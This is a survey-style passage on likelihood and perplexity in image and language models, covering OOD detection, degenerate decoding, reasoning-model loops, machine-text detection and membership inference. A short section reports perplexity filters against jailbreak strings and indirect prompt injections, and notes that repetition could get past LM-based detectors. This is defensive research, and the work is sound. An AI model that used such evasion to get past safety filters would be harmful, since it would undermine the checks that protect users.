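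They also tried adding an "anything else" class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines learned this class from pictures of cups and skyscrapers. It then correctly put bottles and cans in this class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which many applications need to classify correctly.

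### Better fit, worse detection

Li and colleagues also tested whether a better density model of the features improves out-of-distribution detection. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to ResNet-50 features, with a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then gradually moved this matrix towards the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the features vary. The likelihood of in-distribution test data fell, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. This may be because the fitted matrix gives great weight to directions in which ImageNet features hardly vary, whether or not new objects differ in those directions.

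In pixel models, the relationship between fit and detection was less regular. Among RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on CelebA, the worst-fitting ones detected CIFAR-10 poorly. Detection improved with better fit up to a point and then declined. Järve and colleagues found that a diffusion model beat simpler densities by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 features. That seems to conflict with these findings, but the two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Järve and colleagues compared types of model without reporting how well each one fitted.

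A constructed example by Li and colleagues shows that a wrong model can detect OOD data better than a correct one. In-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian centred on 0, and OOD data follow a Gaussian of the same width centred on 2. The model is also a Gaussian of that width, with an adjustable centre μ. Maximum likelihood sets μ to 0, so the model matches the in-distribution data exactly. Thresholding its density gives an AUROC of only 0.855, because this also flags in-distribution values far below 0, where OOD data are very rare.

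Moving μ to the left makes values on the right look more anomalous and values on the left less so. At μ = −2, the KL divergence rises from 0 to 2 nats, but the AUROC is 0.921, nearly the best any detector can achieve. Moving μ further left can make the fit arbitrarily bad without harming detection.

The example depends on the OOD data being on the right. If those data were centred on −2 instead, the model with μ = −2 would have an AUROC of 0.145, while the perfect model would still have 0.855. So an engineer who doesn't know which side anomalies will appear on has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

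## Why the most probable text is abnormal text

Image models assign their highest likelihoods to images they almost never generate, such as flat grey squares. Similarly, the most probable outputs of language models are often empty or endlessly repetitive, and readers rate them poorly.

### Total likelihood and perplexity

Language models use the same chain rule as PixelCNN, so the log-likelihood of a text y, log p(y), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The last token is an end symbol. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, this symbol lets the model define a single distribution over texts of every length. The images in a dataset all have the same number of values, but texts differ in length, and the total log-likelihood depends heavily on it. Researchers therefore often divide the total by the number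 of tokens T, which they call length normalisation. Perplexity turns the result into a positive number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · log p(y))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to three possible replies:

| Reply | Token probabilities, including the end symbol | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
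|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | −3.00 | 20 |
| "The cat slept" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.8 | −5.52 | 3.98 |
| "Ha" eight times | 0.05, 0.5, six of 0.9, 0.1 | −6.62 | 2.09 |

Neither total likelihood nor perplexity ranks the ordinary sentence first. Total likelihood is highest for the empty reply, because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The laughter has the best perplexity because its run of predictable tokens outweighs the surprising ones at the start and end.

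The advantage of short texts grows quickly as the correct translation gets longer. If every token of a correct translation has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token translation has a probability of about 0.001, and a 40-token translation about 10⁻¹². An empty output with a probability of one in a million would be less probable than the 10-token translation but more probable than the 40-token one.

### The empty translation

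Translation systems usually look for a probable output with beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only the n most probable partial ones at each step, so it can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds it. Since adding a token can only lower the log-likelihood, the search can drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far.

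The experiment translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step.

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The system translated well only because its usual search failed to find the most probable output. A larger and better network still assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. The original network did so for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the model ranked the empty output first and the best translation tenth.

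Length normalisation corrected the length of the exact search's translations, but they still scored slightly below those from beam search. On the 48% of sentences used for this test, the exact search scored 27.2 without normalisation and 36.4 with it, while beam search scored 37.0. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to match the length of beam search's output, it also scored 37.0. In translation, most of the quality lost under exact search is therefore due to the length of its output.

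*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model can have an absurd most probable output, so an empty one is not necessarily a sign of a fault in the model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10. A bad output is the most probable one if ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, sampling from a perfect model would almost never produce a bad output, yet each bad output would be far more probable than any single good abstract. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third for a bad output to be the most probable.

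If this argument is right, the empty output should be the most probable one most often when many good answers exist. Exact searches on larger models support this. For the general-purpose model LLaMA-7B, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 16% and 7.7% of instructions, mainly open-ended questions.

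Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, using a translation model and a story model. These outputs were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. But the search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens, and outputs that short have little room for repetition.

### Repetition

In longer text, high likelihood leads to repeated phrases. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

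| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, n = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

At these perplexities, a 200-token passage from beam search is about 10¹⁸⁴ times as probable as one written by a person, so a better search could not fix the repetition. With beams of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, again producing empty output.

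Loops continue because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Single predictions are also more repetitive than human text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62% of the tokens a model predicted had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% in human text.

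Human text rarely stays highly predictable for several tokens in a row, and less probable words, which carry more information, keep appearing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is inherent in language, since people avoid stating the obvious.

Random sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Under a perfect model, the sampled text would have the same perplexity as human text, but here its perplexity was nearly twice as high. GPT-2 therefore gave too much probability to unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling corrects for this by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.95.

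### Where quality peaks

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes across the whole range of likelihoods. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate GPT-2's 30-token continuations of news articles and other web text. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 (a perplexity of about 7) and then fell. Length cannot explain the fall, because all the continuations were equally long.

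For an opening about a company's phone menu, a nonsensical continuation had a log-likelihood of −229, a reasonable one −86, and one that repeated the opening −23. Continuations beyond the peak had a total probability of less than 0.5%, so random sampling will seldom produce one.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues then built a sampler that favoured high-likelihood texts but rejected any beyond the peak. Raters liked its output less than any other method's. One reason was that the peak varied between openings, so a single cutoff discarded almost nothing for some and nearly half the samples for others. Likelihood also leaves out much of what readers care about. When raters compared texts with equal likelihoods, they clearly preferred the ones generated by favouring probable tokens at each step to the ones sampled at random.

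### A biased coin

The most probable sequence can be atypical, as in the earlier example of a source of As and Bs, and the effect is much stronger for longer sequences. If a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.7, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who completed 100 tosses every second would wait about 100 million years, on average, to see it.

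Any particular sequence with 70 heads is about 10¹¹ times less probable than the all-heads sequence. But there are 2.9 × 10²⁵ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8.7%. The number of heads falls between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time.

The negative log-probability of a result is also called its information. Heads carries 0.357 nats and tails 1.204, so the coin's entropy, which is its average information per toss, is 0.611 nats. A sequence of 100 tosses with 70 heads has exactly this average, while a sequence of all heads averages only 0.357 nats per toss.

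### Information close to the average

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to language in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They propose that text seems human when the information it carries is close to the entropy of the distribution of human text. Text with less information is dull, and text with more is hard to follow. The theory of typical sets does not strictly apply, because a language model stops at the end symbol, but the intuition is similar.

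For each story opening or news article, researchers estimated a model's entropy from 100 samples. They then had people rate stories and summaries produced in several ways. Texts with information within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range. The worst-rated texts mostly had too little information.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, turned this into a rule for generating text, applied to each word instead of the whole text:

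1. Compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the next word.
2. Rank the possible words by how close their information is to that entropy.
3. Keep words from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of these words and draw one at random.

Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.22 nats, and the words carry 0.69, 1.61, 1.61 and 2.30 nats of information. The information in each of the two words with a probability of 0.2 is closest to the entropy. With τ = 0.4, the rule keeps only those two words and excludes the most probable one.

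The rule has a weakness when applied to the biased coin. The surprisal of heads is 0.254 nats from the entropy and that of tails is 0.593, so heads ranks first. With any τ up to 0.7, the rule keeps only heads and produces the all-heads sequence. In an ordinary sequence of tosses, surprisals above and below the entropy average out close to it, but the rule requires each toss to be close. This matters less for language when many words have a surprisal near the entropy.

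In tests on stories, the rule's best average rating was 4.15 out of 5. Nucleus sampling reached 4.13 and human text 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02, so the differences could be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was that most values of τ gave about as little repetition as human text, while other methods needed more careful tuning.

The results for summaries fit the theory less well. Beam search had the highest average rating, 4.35, although its summaries had a perplexity of only 1.39, compared with 10.29 for human summaries. Meister and colleagues argue that in tasks with few reasonable next words, the most probable words often have information content closest to the entropy, but readers liked summaries that carried much less information per word than human ones. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, still describes beam search as effective for translation and summarisation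 but less suited to dialogue and stories.

### Aligned and reasoning models

Chatbots usually receive further training after learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the ideal result of this training:

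log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here p is the model before training, q is the model after it, r is the reward, β controls how close q stays to p, and Z is a constant. Over a large set of samples from q, the average of log q is close to minus the entropy of q, which is fixed. Since log p + r/β = log q + log Z, the averages of log p and r/β must add up to nearly the same total for every such set. If one set's average log p is 5 nats lower than another's, its average r/β is about 5 higher.

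In experiments with a version of Llama 2 7B, log-likelihood and reward were positively correlated across individual responses (0.38), but their averages were negatively correlated across sets of responses (−0.93). The negative correlation was calculated from 50,000 resampled sets, but these came from only 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

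Temperature controls how strongly a sampler favours probable tokens. A temperature of t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results, so a t close to 0 amounts to greedy search. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a school mathematics competition to several open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

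Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperatures. The rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Harder problems caused more loops. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have reduced the problem Holtzman and colleagues described, and long reasoning has brought it back.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning. A small model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in only 4%. A perfect imitation would have looped equally often. In their simple example, the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier one 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of five steps is right, maximum likelihood training splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back,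 still at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy search picks it every time.

Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the small models still write longer responses than the model they imitate. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops.

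Low perplexity does not guarantee correct predictions in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a compact Transformer predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the same model predicts wrongly. The proof does not establish how often such sequences occur in practice.

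## Perplexity as a detector of unfamiliar, machine-written or memorised text

Although the most probable text is often abnormal, engineers take high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar inputs or hostile prompts, and low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote a text or that a model saw it in training. Perplexity does carry some information about familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of a statement under OLMo, an open language model, is closely related to how often the statement's word sequences occur in Dolma, the model's training corpus. But perplexity also depends on how predictable a text is in general, so a simple new sentence can have the same perplexity as a complicated one that the model has memorised.

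### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can be unfamiliar to a classifier. In a background shift, the style or domain changes but the task does not, as when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the content that determines the label changes, as when a classifier receives news stories on topics it was not trained on.

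They compared two alarms on 14 pairs of datasets. One was the perplexity of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. The other was the confidence of a classifier fine-tuned on the same texts, with low confidence marking an anomaly. If background and content are independent, as the background ratio assumes, and the background does not depend on the class, then

P(class | x) ∝ p(content | class) · P(class)

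The background does not appear in this formula, so a change of style does not affect an ideal classifier's confidence, though it does affect the density. The density also varies with harmless differences in background, which can hide a change of content. In a simulation where 40 of 200 features carried content, even the exact density was generally worse than the exact classifier at detecting new content.

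The table gives AUROCs on real text. MNLI and SNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second.

| Training data → OOD data | Change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics → 36 other topics | Content | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry → ten others | Content | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews → business reviews | Style | 0.987 | 0.575 |
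| SNLI → MNLI | Style | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI → MNLI with a repeated phrase added | Style | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI → pairs that differ by an opposite word | Content | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Across the 14 main pairs, perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 that differed in style and worse on the two that differed in content. However, detecting a change of style is not always useful. The classifier trained on film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews, so flagging every business review would have interrupted a system that was working.

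The last two rows come from separate tests with artificially altered sentences. The perplexity ranking is reversed in these tests because the altered pairs contain repetition, and language models give repetitive text a high likelihood. A simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of the altered pairs detected them easily, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.973. Arora and his co-authors warn that someone could use repetition to get past a detector based on a language model.

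### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tests perplexity on models that turn one text into another. For these models, perplexity measures how predictable the output is given the input, not how familiar the input is. The paper describes a summariser trained on BBC articles that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Stock phrases are easy to predict, so a useless summary can have low perplexity.

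For this summariser, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It did better on forum posts and dialogues, which looked less like news, with AUROCs of 0.800 to 0.909. For an English–French translation model, its AUROC was 0.343 on computing texts, 0.363 on medical texts and 0.657 on the Koran.

Their alternative averages the network's internal vectors over all tokens, which gives one vector z per text. They fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of the training texts and another to those of a broad collection of web text, and used the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances:

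score(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

MD is the distance from the training texts and MD₀ is the distance from the web texts. A squared Mahalanobis distance equals −2 times a Gaussian log-density, up to a constant, so the score MD − MD₀ is a likelihood ratio over learned features. The score had an AUROC of 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles when computed from the outputs. When computed from the inputs, it had an AUROC of 0.959 on computing texts and 0.840 on medical ones. Subtracting MD₀ raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail inputs from 0.651 to 0.828.

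No method reliably detected legal texts, and the difference in distances scored only 0.389 on them. These texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them well, so missing them did little harm.

Perplexity was more useful for predicting the quality of an output. On BBC articles, its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to 0.068 on dialogues, so perplexity became less informative as the inputs became less familiar. Across all the datasets, perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.300, and adding its percentile rank to that of the feature-based score raised it to 0.415.

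Perplexity sometimes works better than distances between features. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested both on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a broad mixture of text called the Pile. The average AUROC over five kinds of OOD text was 0.776 for perplexity, 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.867 for the paper's own method, which learns how to weight the tokens instead of averaging them. The AUROC for perplexity ranged from 0.992 on Twitter posts to 0.483 on reports.

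### A fine-tuned model and its base model

Companies often adapt a general language model to one subject by training it further, and then have both versions available. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide one likelihood by the other:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high S marks a text as OOD. Using the base model as the reference for anomalies assumes that unfamiliar inputs are still ordinary human language. Using the uniform reference implicit in Bishop's method would amount to assuming they are random keystrokes.

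The table shows AUROCs for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| In-distribution → OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts → full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant → requests it doesn't cover | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails → spam (Enron) | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages → spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

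The 0.008 is mostly due to length, because the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences and so have lower total likelihood. For example, suppose a post of 300 tokens has a log-likelihood of −960 under the base model and −900 under the fine-tuned one, while a sentence of 20 tokens has −80 and −82. The fine-tuned model gives the sentence a far higher likelihood than the post, but the logarithm of S is −60 for the post and +2 for the sentence, so the ratio correctly marks the sentence as unfamiliar. Perplexity would also have removed much of the length effect, so total likelihood is a weak baseline here.

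The base model is a poor reference for detecting spam in text messages. Spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, so their messages do not resemble ordinary language and the base model gives them low likelihood too. Andi Zhang and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000 by fine-tuning the reference model on examples of spam, but a detector of unknown anomalies would not have such examples.

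Short questions were also difficult. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130 on general yes-or-no questions. The researchers then had the model answer first, because it tends to answer unfamiliar questions strangely. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated a percentage of states and concluded that the answer was 30. The ratio for the answer, given the question, had an AUROC of 0.751. For a legal model, this ratio reached only 0.131, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.888.

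### Hostile prompts and system logs

Some attacks on chatbots use strings that are generated by computer search and look like gibberish, and these have very high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that a perplexity filter caught all such strings in its tests. The filter let through harmful requests written in plain language, because its threshold was at least as high as the highest perplexity among those requests.

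*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material such as emails, likewise predicts that a perplexity filter will work only against unreadable text. It says that code, web links and mathematics can cause false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documents, specialist jargon and multilingual text.

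The Gemini researchers chose their threshold by fixing the false-alarm rate on harmless emails. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an unreadable attack, a filter that catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless prompts will raise 100 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million prompts.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the same idea to computer logs to find intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. The method trains a language model on normal logs and flags an entry if its perplexity, given earlier entries, exceeds a threshold. The earlier entries help because an entry that is rare overall may be normal in its context. The method assumes that attacks change the vocabulary, syntax or order of the entries, so it would miss an attack that leaves all three looking normal.

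### When low perplexity is the alarm

Detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity rather than high. Chatbots usually choose fairly probable words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. But some people also write predictably. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

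To test whether word choice was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with vocabulary more like a native speaker's. The share flagged fell to 11.8%, even though a machine had now edited the essays. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised the share flagged from 5.2% to 56.7%. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make its own college admission essays more literary, the detection rate fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

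The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words.

A larger study suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with versions that professional editors had corrected. Each pair had the same author and content, so only the editing differed. Across 13 detectors, the false-positive rate on human-written text ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

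### Measuring predictability with two models

A prompt can also make machine text look human-written. When GPT-4 writes about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the words are predictable given the prompt. But a detector usually doesn't have the prompt, so the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" raises the perplexity above the average for human text.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this by estimating how high the perplexity should be. Their score uses two closely related models that share a vocabulary:

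B = average loss on the actual tokens / average cross-entropy between the two models' predictions

The numerator is the log-perplexity under one model. The denominator is the average loss one model would have if the other chose the next token at each position in the text. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it has less effect on the ratio. The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 but a score of 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which the detector labels text as machine-written.

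If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy of the model's predictions, and text sampled from the model would score about 1. The method therefore resembles the typicality test, which also compares an input's loss with an expected value. But Binoculars uses a different expected value for each text and flags a text only if its score is too low.

The detector found more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. It also correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, both before and after grammar correction. This result is encouraging, but the essays were not the ones Liang and colleagues used. In languages that were rare in the models' training data, the detector still flagged few human texts but missed much of the machine-written text.

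The method made a different kind of error on famous human texts, placing three of 11 on the machine side of the threshold. The US Constitution scored 0.76. Hans and colleagues consider these results consistent with the method's purpose, since a language model could easily generate a text it has memorised.

Other detectors make similar comparisons. *DetectLLM* (2023) divides a text's log-likelihood by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks among the model's predictions. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's likelihood with the likelihood expected for alternative tokens under the model. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) describes raw perplexity as a likelihood ratio without its denominator, the probability of the text under human writing. Supplying that denominator with a GPT-2 trained on human text raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 when the human texts were from the New York Times, but weakened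 detection of text from other generators.

Recent results vary widely. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, plain log-likelihood has an average score of 0.48 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.67 on news text from six models, including GPT-4o. In another of its tests, on text from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Fast-DetectGPT has an average AUROC of 0.958 on news and 0.993 on stories. The models that generated these texts are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

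In November 2026, *SPADE* (2026) still used Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as baselines, with newer pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families. Commercial detectors increasingly use trained classifiers instead. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero and Pangram as neural classifiers trained on human and machine text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) objects that human writing is too varied for any sample to represent, and treats machine text as in-distribution and human text as out-of-distribution.

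### Finding memorised text

Low perplexity can also suggest that a text was in a model's training data. Trying to determine this is called membership inference, which researchers use to study privacy and copyright. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2 to generate 200,000 texts with each of three sampling methods. They ranked each collection by several scores and checked 100 of the top 1,000 texts in each ranking for passages copied from the training data.

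| Ranking score | Ordinary sampling | High initial temperature | Prompts from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Ratio to the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The numbers are memorised texts per 100 checked. Most of the false hits for perplexity were strings that repeated a phrase. Dividing the log-perplexity by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program, removes many of them. Suppose a repeated phrase and a memorised software licence both have a log-perplexity of 0.5, but compress to 40 and 700 bytes. Their ratios are 0.0125 and 0.0007, and the lower ratio ranks the licence as more likely to be memorised. Serrà and colleagues had also used a compressor to correct image likelihoods, but they subtracted the compressed size instead of dividing by it.

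With compression as the reference, the search found mostly common texts such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. It found 13 and 10 such strings respectively when two smaller versions of GPT-2 were each used as the reference, probably because smaller models have less capacity to memorise rare text.

Plain perplexity is also a weak detector of memorised sequences in models of DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) took the lowest-perplexity output from each of 27 runs. None met the criterion for a copied stretch of 500 bases, and 26 failed checks for repetitive or overly simple sequences.

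Text that a model has fully memorised can be easier to recognise. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B's predictions on a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits per token, and that the passage's log-perplexity was several standard deviations below that average.

### Tests on ordinary training documents

Carlini and colleagues looked for the most extreme cases among hundreds of thousands of outputs, which is much easier than deciding whether an ordinary document was in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for the latter task on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the largest model and the Pile as a whole, the AUROC was 0.513 for the model's loss, 0.515 for the ratio of loss to compressed size and 0.558 for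 comparison with another language model. Computer code from GitHub was the only kind of text on which any method exceeded 0.6.

They give two main reasons. The first is that developers usually train a large model on each document about once, which leaves little trace of any single document. Training for more passes made the tests more successful. The second is that new documents share many phrases with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles, and 76.9% of those in unseen GitHub code, already appeared there.

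Some earlier tests may have succeeded by detecting differences in date, because researchers had compared training documents with newer ones from the same source. Duan and colleagues also found that when they changed a few tokens in a training document, the tests often rated it less likely to be training data than a document the model had never seen.

Later results are mostly similar. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, found that most methods did not significantly outperform simple baselines, and that researchers have neglected the problem of choosing a threshold. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that trains many reference models and so needs much more compute. The attack worked on models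 of up to a billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Pooling documents makes membership tests more accurate, as pooling images did for the typicality test. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership tests succeed on large models only when they combine evidence from many documents. Suppose the mean scores of training documents and new ones differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test on one document then has an AUROC of about 0.53, while a test on the average of 400 independent documents has an AUROC of about 0.92. Pooling can therefore help a publisher whose whole archive may have been used for training, but not someone who wants to check a single letter.

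All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Duan and colleagues found that the tests worked slightly better on larger models but appeared to work less well on models with larger training sets, so results for the largest models are hard to predict.

### What each score needs as a reference

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) treats many scores used in machine-text detection and membership inference as approximations to a likelihood ratio. Detectors of unfamiliar text can be viewed the same way. In all three tasks, the raw likelihood depends on both the property being detected and how predictable the text is in general. Comparing it with a suitable reference removes much of the effect of general predictability.

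| Question | Ideal reference | Substitutes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text unfamiliar? | The distribution of the unfamiliar texts | Base model, or Gaussian fitted to web text |
| Did a machine write it? | The distribution of human writing | Predictions of a second model, or a model trained on human text |
| Was it in the training data? | The same model trained without it | Compressor, smaller model or separately trained models |

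The result depends on the quality of the reference model. For membership tests, that model should be trained on the same kind of text but on different documents. Duan and colleagues tried several existing models as references and found that most worked poorly, even in combination. Developers collect training data from the same web, so models trained on similar text often have many training documents in common.

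## What the finding changed in safety work

Engineers had hoped to use Bishop's method as a safety filter in front of classifiers, robots and diagnostic systems. After 2018, researchers largely stopped relying on pixel likelihoods for this, and some began to doubt that a filter should test whether an input is familiar.

### Distributional shift as a safety problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed distributional shift as one of five research problems. It occurs when a system learns from data with one distribution and then has to work on data with another. Their example was a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then uses them in an office, or tries to wash a pet with soap. They wanted such a system to perform well on new data often, and to recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously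 or ask a person. Bishop's filter was one way to pursue the second goal.

They discussed several methods and had doubts about each. Importance weighting estimates performance on the new data by giving each labelled training example a weight of p*(x)/p₀(x). This assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, which nobody can test without new labels. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the distributions are far apart. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the weights have a variance of 1.7 when the centres are 1 apart. When the centres are 3 apart, the variance is about 8,100, and a handful of examples determine the estimate.

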